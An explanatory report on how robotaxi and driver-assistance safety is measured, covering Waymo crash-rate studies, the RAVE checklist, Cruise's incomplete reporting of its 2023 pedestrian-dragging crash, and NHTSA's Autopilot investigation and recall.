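San Francisco's 35% figure is based on 25 crashes, and by a standard calculation the true figure could be from 4% to 58%. The areas compared also differ, because the human figures cover the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

Waymo's baselines provide a rough check on this. Without the 32% correction, its human rates for injury crashes are 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and about 1.69 in Los Angeles. The IIHS figures are 1.33 and 1.73, so two groups working separately got nearly the same answer. But in San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 4.56 and the IIHS's is 1.27. Dense streets must explain part of that gap, since Waymo's figure is for the places where its cars drive. If so, the IIHS understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. But geography probably doesn't explain all of a more than threefold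 difference, which makes Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes there less secure than its claims for Phoenix or Los Angeles.

Even when the two studies are combined in the way least favorable to Waymo, its crash rate is 55% lower than the human rate. Waymo's own count, 0.67 crashes per million miles, includes every alleged injury, while the IIHS's human rate of 1.49 includes only injuries in police reports. The years and the mix of cities differ somewhat between the two.

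The mileage data for human drivers also has problems. The official estimate for Phoenix fell 18% in 2024 and the one for San Francisco rose 28%, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may reflect an error or a change in state reporting. These shifts raise the human crash rate in Phoenix and lower it in San Francisco, but the researchers tested their conclusions and found that they were not affected. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. They couldn't adjust for this difference because they had no mileage by time of day or speed limit.

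### How much depends on the researchers' judgment

Teoh and colleagues consider the subjective coding perhaps their study's main limitation. Waymo filed reports on 372 driverless crashes that survived the first rounds of exclusions, and the answer depends heavily on which of them count:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded yes | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
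| Yes and maybe (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. That isn't a fair comparison, but a careless user of the federal data would make it. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, about 139 of the 308 crashes coded "no" would have to be crashes a human driver would have reported, which means the researchers would have to be wrong about nearly half of them.

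Teoh and colleagues tested their coding against the federal reports, some of which mention the police. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes as reportable. But the figures seem to suggest they counted too few, because the "no" group is very large and 16% of it is a lot of crashes. Applying those shares to all 736 crashes gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 in the study. Applying them to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83, and an advantage of 59% over human drivers. However, police may turn up for a robotaxi when they wouldn't for an ordinary car, and they don't always file a report when they do.

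Jang had a language model classify the same crashes using written rules. It classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its advantage over human drivers would be about 61%, and the gap remains large under the other alternatives too.

### Empty cars

Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS's final count, 31 had nobody inside. Part of the study's 81% reduction in injury crashes is therefore due to some cars having no occupants to injure.

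Including injuries of unknown severity, someone was or may have been hurt in 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo and 15 of the 33 with an occupied one. On that broader count, Waymo's rate is 75% below the human rate. If crashes with empty cars had led to injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, it would be 66% below. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day from trips without them.

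Waymo has a good answer to the objection about empty cars. It says that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk could itself benefit the public, unless robotaxis add so many miles of driving that the benefit disappears.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

The IIHS found no fatal crashes involving automated cars in its period, which sounds impressive until we ask how many to expect. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average. For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none is

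$$P(0) = e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$$

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same clean record. To rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%:

$$e^{-0.022\,m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 136 \text{ million miles}$$

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average about 1.5 fatal crashes over 136 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none.

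Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, twice that distance. At the same human rate, that would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test. Its figures work out to three crashes involving serious injury or death, not counting those still awaiting a police report, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The record would rule out a rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles only if no more than one of the three was fatal.

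The human rate of 0.022 may also be too high for the streets Waymo uses. About a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, while none of Waymo's 64 crashes were. Deaths are more common at high speed, so a fairer human rate would probably be lower, which would increase the mileage needed.

The record since June includes at least one death. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo may have been unable to prevent the crash. But the human crash rate also includes crashes that drivers couldn't have prevented, so a fair comparison has to include this one once Waymo's figures cover Dallas through August.

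The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. The difference between three crashes and 58 is far too large to be chance, even though Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the trillions of miles Americans drive. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet, and a reduction this large shows up in relatively few miles. This doesn't show that deaths have fallen by the same 95%, since fatal crashes aren't simply worse versions of the ones that injure people.

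### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang's study doesn't need mileage because it examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have, not how many. It compares 828 incidents from all companies between 2021 and 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven cars, after narrowing the automated incidents to driverless crashes serious enough to compare.

Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as by turning left into oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The first result depends more than the second on the language model that sorted the crashes, because the federal form doesn't record which way the vehicles were heading.

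A fleet can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers without having fewer of them per mile. If it had as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers and twice as many of every other kind, its single-vehicle share would be lower by almost half. The finding still agrees with the IIHS, which had mileage data and found that Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower.

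Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. The method, known as quasi-induced exposure, uses being hit from behind as a stand-in for miles driven, because cars that spend more time on the road are hit more often.

This assumption could fail if robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. They would then get hit more often, and the ratio would make them look better than they are. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues consider the approach "likely ill-suited" to automated driving because the software controls everything the car does and probably affects every type of crash. The IIHS figures suggest the opposite bias for Waymo. Per mile, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles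 rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though with 13 such crashes that difference could be chance. The ratio between the two would therefore understate the improvement in Waymo's own driving.

The method's main advantage is that it can include companies that publish nothing. But when Jang left out the dominant operator, the ratio ranged from zero to 0.45, so the other companies have had too few crashes for a precise estimate. Driverless crashes are also hard to select because Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". A search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

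### The RAVE checklist

Choices like these let a company or a critic pick the method that gives the answer they prefer. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations meant to limit that freedom. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The group behind the checklist met in Washington in January 2024, and its authors came from Waymo, Cruise, the IIHS, insurers and universities.

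The checklist's most important recommendation is to make the crashes and miles comparable for automated and human drivers before calculating anything. If researchers can't remove a bias, they should test how much it affects the results or err toward understating the automated system's safety. The IIHS followed this advice when it counted the uncertain cases. Researchers should also describe the fleet and every step of the analysis in enough detail for someone with the same data to repeat it, and be cautious about using minor crashes to predict severe ones.

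The checklist also recommends publishing crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which Tesla uses in its publicity. In the checklist's example, one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a baseline of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both go 250,000 more miles between crashes than their baselines, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

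The checklist has since helped prompt work on an international standard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, would go further and have companies publish their baselines and reporting periods before they have driven many miles. As the data grow, companies are more tempted to wait for a comparison that looks good and announce only that one.

Lin and colleagues treat studies that account for mileage as stronger evidence than incident reports alone, but warn that the comparison's validity still depends on the baseline, the place and the operating conditions. A checklist can expose a poorly chosen baseline but can't make up for human mileage data that nobody has collected.

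### What critics say is missing

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* answered the question in its headline with "We Don't Know". Critics often complained at the time that Waymo's own staff had done most of the analysis. When asked about this in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of the company's data agreed that outside work would be more credible but said that "no one else has picked up the baton".

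The IIHS has now partly done so, though it checked Waymo's method more than its records. It chose its own baselines and decided for itself which crashes to count. But the mileage and the crash descriptions came from Waymo, and nearly all the descriptions in the federal data had something redacted. The two organisations also have ties, since Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with people from Waymo.

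Koopman argues that Waymo's claims are overstated, that it will be years before anyone knows the overall effect on safety, and that the results wouldn't apply to other companies. He is right about other companies, and right that the effect on deaths will take years to know. He seems wrong about injuries, because Waymo's result holds up well under different baselines and ways of counting. He also expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time. In one incident, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. A low overall crash rate doesn't show whether the car handled that street properly, nor would it reveal the faults behind Waymo's recalls.

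A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans makes a more direct challenge. It accepts that Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall, but puts Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the report, points out that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. That implies about three crashes, so few that the true ratio could be anything from about 0.3 to more than 4.

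The comparison is also between drivers in New York and Waymo's cars in other cities. If both the 1.5 and Waymo's 95% were correct, New York's ride-hail drivers would be roughly thirty times safer than ordinary drivers in Waymo's cities. It seems more likely that the two sides count serious injuries differently. Professional drivers would still be a useful baseline for a taxi service, but Waymo says there is no public data to build one across a wide range of crash types.

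### Companies that withhold their mileage

None of these comparisons is possible for Waymo's competitors. In the IIHS study, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes that people might have reported to police. If its cars drove 5 million miles in that time, its rate was 2 per million miles, about half the human rate of 4.06, but if they drove 1 million, its rate was 10, more than twice the human rate. The crash reports would be the same in both cases, so we can't determine the rate from them. The same problem applies to Cruise, which had 50 such crashes.

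Waymo's good record doesn't show how safe its competitors are, because they use different software and cars and drive on different streets. A company with a poor record also has an obvious reason not to publish its miles, so it would be unwise to assume that companies that don't publish them perform as well as Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues want researchers to be able to download the federal data and get a result immediately, without weeks of reading. They propose that NHTSA:

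- mark the most complete report on each crash, and give every crash a single number that all companies' reports share;
- restrict redactions, and stop companies from withholding an entire description;
- replace vague phrases such as "minor damage" with standard codes, and use the crash types and injury scale of its other databases;
- record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact, and separate remote driving from remote advice;
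- require mileage by month and location, split into driverless and supervised miles.

The researchers also ask states and localities to record the coordinates of every police-reported crash, because many California records lack them and the team had to match place names to maps. The mileage requirement would help the most, but two months before the study came out, NHTSA had declined to add one.

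## Cruise's incomplete reports of the October 2023 pedestrian crash

Teoh and colleagues' method works only if companies describe their crashes fully. In October 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, filed two reports on a San Francisco crash without disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal stopped in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car with no passengers. The Cruise car had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph and ran over her.

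Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that just before impact the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classed the crash as a side impact. As a result, the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the car treated as a fault.

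Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. So the dragging was the part of the crash that was most clearly the fault of Cruise's software.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm went through more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In January 2024, Cruise filed the resulting report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state.

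The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the street, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23. At 3:45 Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman under it. Staff and executives discussed this in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total.

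Cruise's leaders had spent the night focused on early news stories that blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Shortly after midnight, the communications team, which didn't yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". After the 6:45 meeting, senior members of the team knew about the dragging, but staff kept using the statement into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

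The table shows what each audience learned in 2023, according to Quinn Emanuel and the regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars.

| Date | NHTSA | DMV | CPUC | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 3 | Video fails in a morning meeting; Cruise sends the full video at 1:40 p.m. and a written report without the dragging at 2:37 p.m. | Cruise shows video but doesn't mention the dragging | Cruise phones but doesn't mention the dragging | Cruise tells reporters the car stopped immediately |
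| Oct 5–6 | | | Requests information and video | *Forbes* reports the dragging, citing a local politician |
| Oct 10–11 | Ten-day report also omits the dragging | Requests the full video | Hears that the DMV wants a longer video | |
| Oct 13 | Tells Cruise the omission is a concern | Receives the full video | | |
| Oct 16 | Opens a defect investigation | Accuses Cruise of misleading it | | |
| Oct 19 | | | Receives the full video; Cruise's written answer mentions pulling over but not dragging | |
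| Oct 24 | | Suspends driverless permits | Suspends passenger permit | Cruise acknowledges the 20 feet in a blog post |
| Nov 3 | Cruise's updated report describes the movement | | | |

### Meetings in which the video was meant to speak for itself

Cruise planned to play the full video at the October 3 meetings and wait for questions. In their notes, the staff who prepared for the NHTSA meeting called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and they had an answer ready in case anyone asked about it.

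Nobody at NHTSA asked about the car moving again, because Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two people who were there said he also paused it after the first impact, began taking questions and never restarted it. None of the six Cruise employees described the part the officials had missed. Afterwards, one of the company's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the full video.

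Accounts still differ on how much of the video the DMV saw an hour later. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise participants told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full version, but an examination of his computer was inconclusive. The firm thought he had probably played it or tried to, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the ending.

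The accounts from the CPUC and Cruise conflict too. Ashlyn Kong, the CPUC analyst who took Cruise's call, denies in a sworn statement that the company offered her any video (*Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, 2023). The Cruise employee who phoned her remembers offering it, and two internal messages support his account, one of them from October 10, before the dispute began. But even by his account, he didn't tell her about the dragging.

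At 3:30 that afternoon Wood showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and this time it played in full. They asked almost at once whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and had him replay the video up to half a dozen times. Two of the four Cruise employees present had not seen the full video before. The dragging was clear only to people who could see the whole video.

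### The written reports

The written reports also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. The Order's reporting form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to a group for approval. Two lawyers in that group did know. The team changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, and cut a line about the car being undamaged, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report about 17 hours after the crash, well within the one-day deadline.

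For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal thought he meant there were no updates at all. Cruise told NHTSA there were "no updates" and repeated the original narrative, with no sign that a lawyer had checked it. By then NHTSA had received the full video a week earlier, and *Forbes* had published its story.

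Cruise added the car's movement after the crash to its report only on November 3, after GM pressed it to. Even then, it wrote that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

Some Cruise employees argued that the form was only meant to notify NHTSA of a crash, and that the agency already had the video. Quinn Emanuel found this argument hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". NHTSA had requested the video as confidential business information, so a researcher using the public crash data would have had only Cruise's description and no reason to suspect that the car had moved again.

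The Order makes such omissions possible because the company writes the narrative and doesn't have to attach the video or the car's logs. The duty to update doesn't reliably correct them, because it covers only new information. Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed its first report, so an employee looking only for information learned since then could honestly find nothing to add.

Other Cruise crash reports were also incomplete. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company later reviewed its past reports and added details about its software's role or performance to four others. Those four covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and Cruise might never have reviewed them if the October crash had been less serious.

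### How regulators found out

NHTSA learned of the second movement by watching the video it had requested. The DMV learned of it from "another government agency", which it did not name. That agency could have been NHTSA or the city of San Francisco, whose officials had also seen the video. DMV and CPUC staff also shared what they knew on October 11. *Forbes* got the story from Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

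The omission came to light because several agencies were looking into the same crash, at least one had the raw recording, and they talked to each other. A single regulator with only the two written reports would have had little evidence of it. NHTSA also looked beyond company filings when it opened its defect investigation, finding two of the four initial incidents in public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

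### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same day, which Cruise would probably not have done if it had been trying to hide the video's contents from the DMV.

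But Cruise and GM were paying for the review, and the firm interviewed no regulators. The firm also found signs that at least two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. One interviewee recalled hearing that a participant had said something like "we dodged a bullet". The firm argued that this relief doesn't prove anyone had planned in advance to mislead the DMV. That is true, but the relief does suggest that some people knew the DMV had misunderstood what happened and didn't correct it.

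The regulators mostly didn't need to decide what Cruise intended. The DMV suspended the permits partly because it found Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and partly because it considered the cars unsafe. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) notes that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by omitting essential facts, even if the company doesn't mean to mislead. Without addressing motive, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

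Federal prosecutors went further and charged Cruise with providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Companies have reasons to settle besides guilt, and Cruise could have meant to "influence" the investigation by drawing attention to the Nissan, without planning to hide the video. Still, the admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's broad finding. The firm seems right that Cruise had no coordinated plan to conceal the recording, but too generous about the written reports, since some lawyers who saw the first draft knew the car had moved again.

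In a commentary on the law firm's report, the engineer Luu says he thinks the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If so, regulators shouldn't expect good intentions alone to produce complete reports.

### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits effective immediately, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), though the company could still test cars with a safety driver. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

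| Date | Authority | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | More collision reporting |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Two years of extra reporting, which NHTSA could extend by one |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement with a compliance programme |

The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum penalty. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The CPUC's earlier ruling had also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence. Over 15 days, that would come to $1.5 million, the possible fine that Fortune (2024) mentioned. That law applies only where no other penalty does, so the lower figure may have been correct. SFist reports that the CPUC also declined the city transport agency's request for an independent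 investigation and relied on the law firm's review.

NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty was much closer to what the law allowed for the two October reports. If each report counted as one violation a day until November 3, the total would be 54 violations at $26,315 each, or about $1.4 million.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise paid the pedestrian. Losing permission to operate in San Francisco was a far heavier punishment. Most companies filing incident reports don't face that punishment, because they don't need a permit to sell their product.

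Under the consent order, Cruise also had to report its vehicles, miles and mode of operation for each zip code, along with software updates and known traffic violations. These include the exposure data that NHTSA has declined to require from the whole industry. Cruise's first report on its operations was due in late November 2024. In December GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

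## Defect investigations and recalls of Autopilot and later systems

In October 2023, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Cruise, a process that can lead to a recall. Investigators can establish a defect without knowing how far a fleet has driven, so they can act even when outsiders can't calculate a crash rate.

### The stages of a case

NHTSA usually starts a case with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators gather complaints and crash reports and ask the company for data. Many cases end at this stage. NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it saw little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If the evidence supports the concern, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it reviews more crash data and runs its own vehicle tests. The company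 normally files any recall, though NHTSA can order one if the company refuses. The agency can then open a recall query to check whether the remedy works. Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to start a case.

A crash-rate comparison shows whether a system crashes more or less often than something else. In a defect case, the agency asks whether a pattern of failure poses an unreasonable risk. If one model repeatedly hits parked fire engines, investigators don't need to know how many miles it drove without doing so.

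The frequency of incidents can still matter. NHTSA closed a case on Smart Summon, which brings a Tesla to its owner across a parking lot, after confirming 159 incidents and 97 collisions. Nobody was hurt, and the incidents made up less than 1% of uses, according to *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*. The lack of injuries probably mattered more than the low rate, because a 1% chance of hitting a fire engine would be unacceptable.

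### Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles

NHTSA opened its Autopilot case on August 13, 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. It then wrote to Tesla and twelve other carmakers to request production figures, incident reports, and engineering details such as how each system kept drivers attentive. It also asked how the companies judged whether their systems had contributed to a crash. In October it asked Tesla about its nondisclosure agreements with customers testing FSD, which could have discouraged those customers from talking about problems.

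According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), investigators had added six crashes and dropped one by June 2022, for a total of sixteen. All were on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended people to use Autosteer. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, so a typical case would still count as an Autopilot crash under Tesla's five-second rule.

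Detailed data from eleven of the crashes showed that every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine received no warning to pay attention until the final minute, and four of those got none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers apparently satisfied the car's attention check without paying attention to the road.

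This made it harder to blame the drivers alone. NHTSA wrote that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on June 8, 2022.

### Sorting 956 crashes

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them it examined evidence such as onboard video, crash recorders and data logs. The other 510 came from reports under the Order, and there it relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts, which the public sees only in redacted form. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

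| What investigators found | Detailed review | Supplemental review | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled steering but not cruise control | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
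| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set the other 489 aside. Anyone who says Autopilot caused 956 crashes is therefore at least doubling what the agency found. The same is true of anyone who attributes all 29 fatal crashes to Autopilot, since 16 of them are outside those three rows.

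Frontal crashes made up 32% of the crashes in the detailed review and 13% in the supplemental one. Autopilot may have improved, or the two reviews may have drawn on different kinds of reports. That uncertainty would be a serious problem in a crash-rate study, but it matters much less here because NHTSA was looking for a recurring failure and didn't need a representative sample.

The clearest evidence came from 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. A car at 65 mph covers about 480 feet in five seconds, which is enough for an alert driver to stop on a dry road. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

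One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. It closely resembled the 2016 crash near Williston, after which NHTSA had identified no defect. This time the agency focused on what an attentive driver could have seen.

The accidental cancellations show how a counting rule can hide a design problem. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer, but cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed review, 43 happened within five seconds of the cancellation. If Tesla treats the end of Autosteer as the end of Autopilot use, its published rates would include the other twelve as manual-driving crashes.

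### The finding on driver engagement and the recall

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it checked drivers' attention only weakly while letting them use Autopilot very freely. Autopilot resisted a driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

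After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found only nine warranty claims that might be related, as would be expected, because drivers don't file warranty claims for their own inattention.

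Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. It made alerts more prominent, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. An optional setting cancelled cruise control as well as automatic steering when a driver accidentally overrode the steering.

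The same engineering analysis had already led to a recall of FSD, 23V-085, according to autoevolution's *What Is Behind the Massive Tesla FSD Recall*.

### Crashes Tesla didn't know about

NHTSA also found that Tesla did not learn of some crashes with Autopilot on, including severe ones. A car can send an alert only if it has a cellular connection and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Tesla also received data mostly from crashes that set off an explosive safety device, such as an airbag or seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021, according to NHTSA's analysis of national data.

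Suppose cars using Autopilot drive a billion miles and have 1,000 crashes serious enough for a police report. If 18% set off an airbag and 90% of those cars manage to send an alert, Tesla learns of 162:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ million miles}}{1{,}000} = 1 \text{ million miles per crash}, \qquad \frac{1{,}000 \text{ million miles}}{162} \approx 6.2 \text{ million}$$

The published figure would be about six times as good as one based on police reports, almost entirely because it counts only crashes in which airbags deployed. Lost signals add a little to the difference.

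The same problem affects a claim Tesla made the day before it filed the recall. In a post it later republished as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (Tesla, 2024), it reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 652,000 nationally, a ratio of 7.4. If only 18% of the national crashes set off an airbag, counting only those crashes changes the national figure to one per 3.6 million miles and lowers the ratio to 1.3.

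This conversion is crude, partly because Tesla also counts crashes that trigger seat-belt tensioners. It implies that manually driven Teslas, with one crash per 1.40 million miles, crash 2.6 times as often as the average car, which is hard to believe. Still, the definition of a crash could alone account for most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over the national average.

Missing crashes cancel out of a comparison within Tesla's own fleet only if Tesla misses the same share with Autopilot on and off. If $c$ is the share of crashes that Tesla counts and $r$ is the true crash rate, then

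$$\frac{\text{published Autopilot rate}}{\text{published manual rate}} = \frac{c_A}{c_M} \times \frac{r_A}{r_M}$$

The same counting rule can count a different share of Autopilot crashes than of manual ones. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on fast roads, where a crash is more likely to set off an airbag but also more likely to destroy the antenna. If Tesla counted 14% of Autopilot crashes and 16% of manual ones, Autopilot would appear to crash an eighth less often even if the two were equally safe.

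Lost connections can also affect the crash and mileage counts differently. A car that never goes online is missing from both, which may distort the crash rate only slightly. But a car that uploads its mileage for years and then loses its antenna in a crash adds miles without adding the crash.

Most of the Tesla rivals NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla received automatic alerts, but NHTSA concluded that these didn't fully explain why Tesla's crash reports differed from its rivals'. The agency said that besides counting reports, it had looked at how long hazards were visible and whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

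### Checking the remedy

NHTSA opened a recall query on April 25, 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot case. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved slippery roads and five followed accidental steering overrides.

In NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, technicians found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The setting meant to prevent confusion after a steering override was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include updates Tesla had released to reduce hydroplaning and certain turn-lane crashes.

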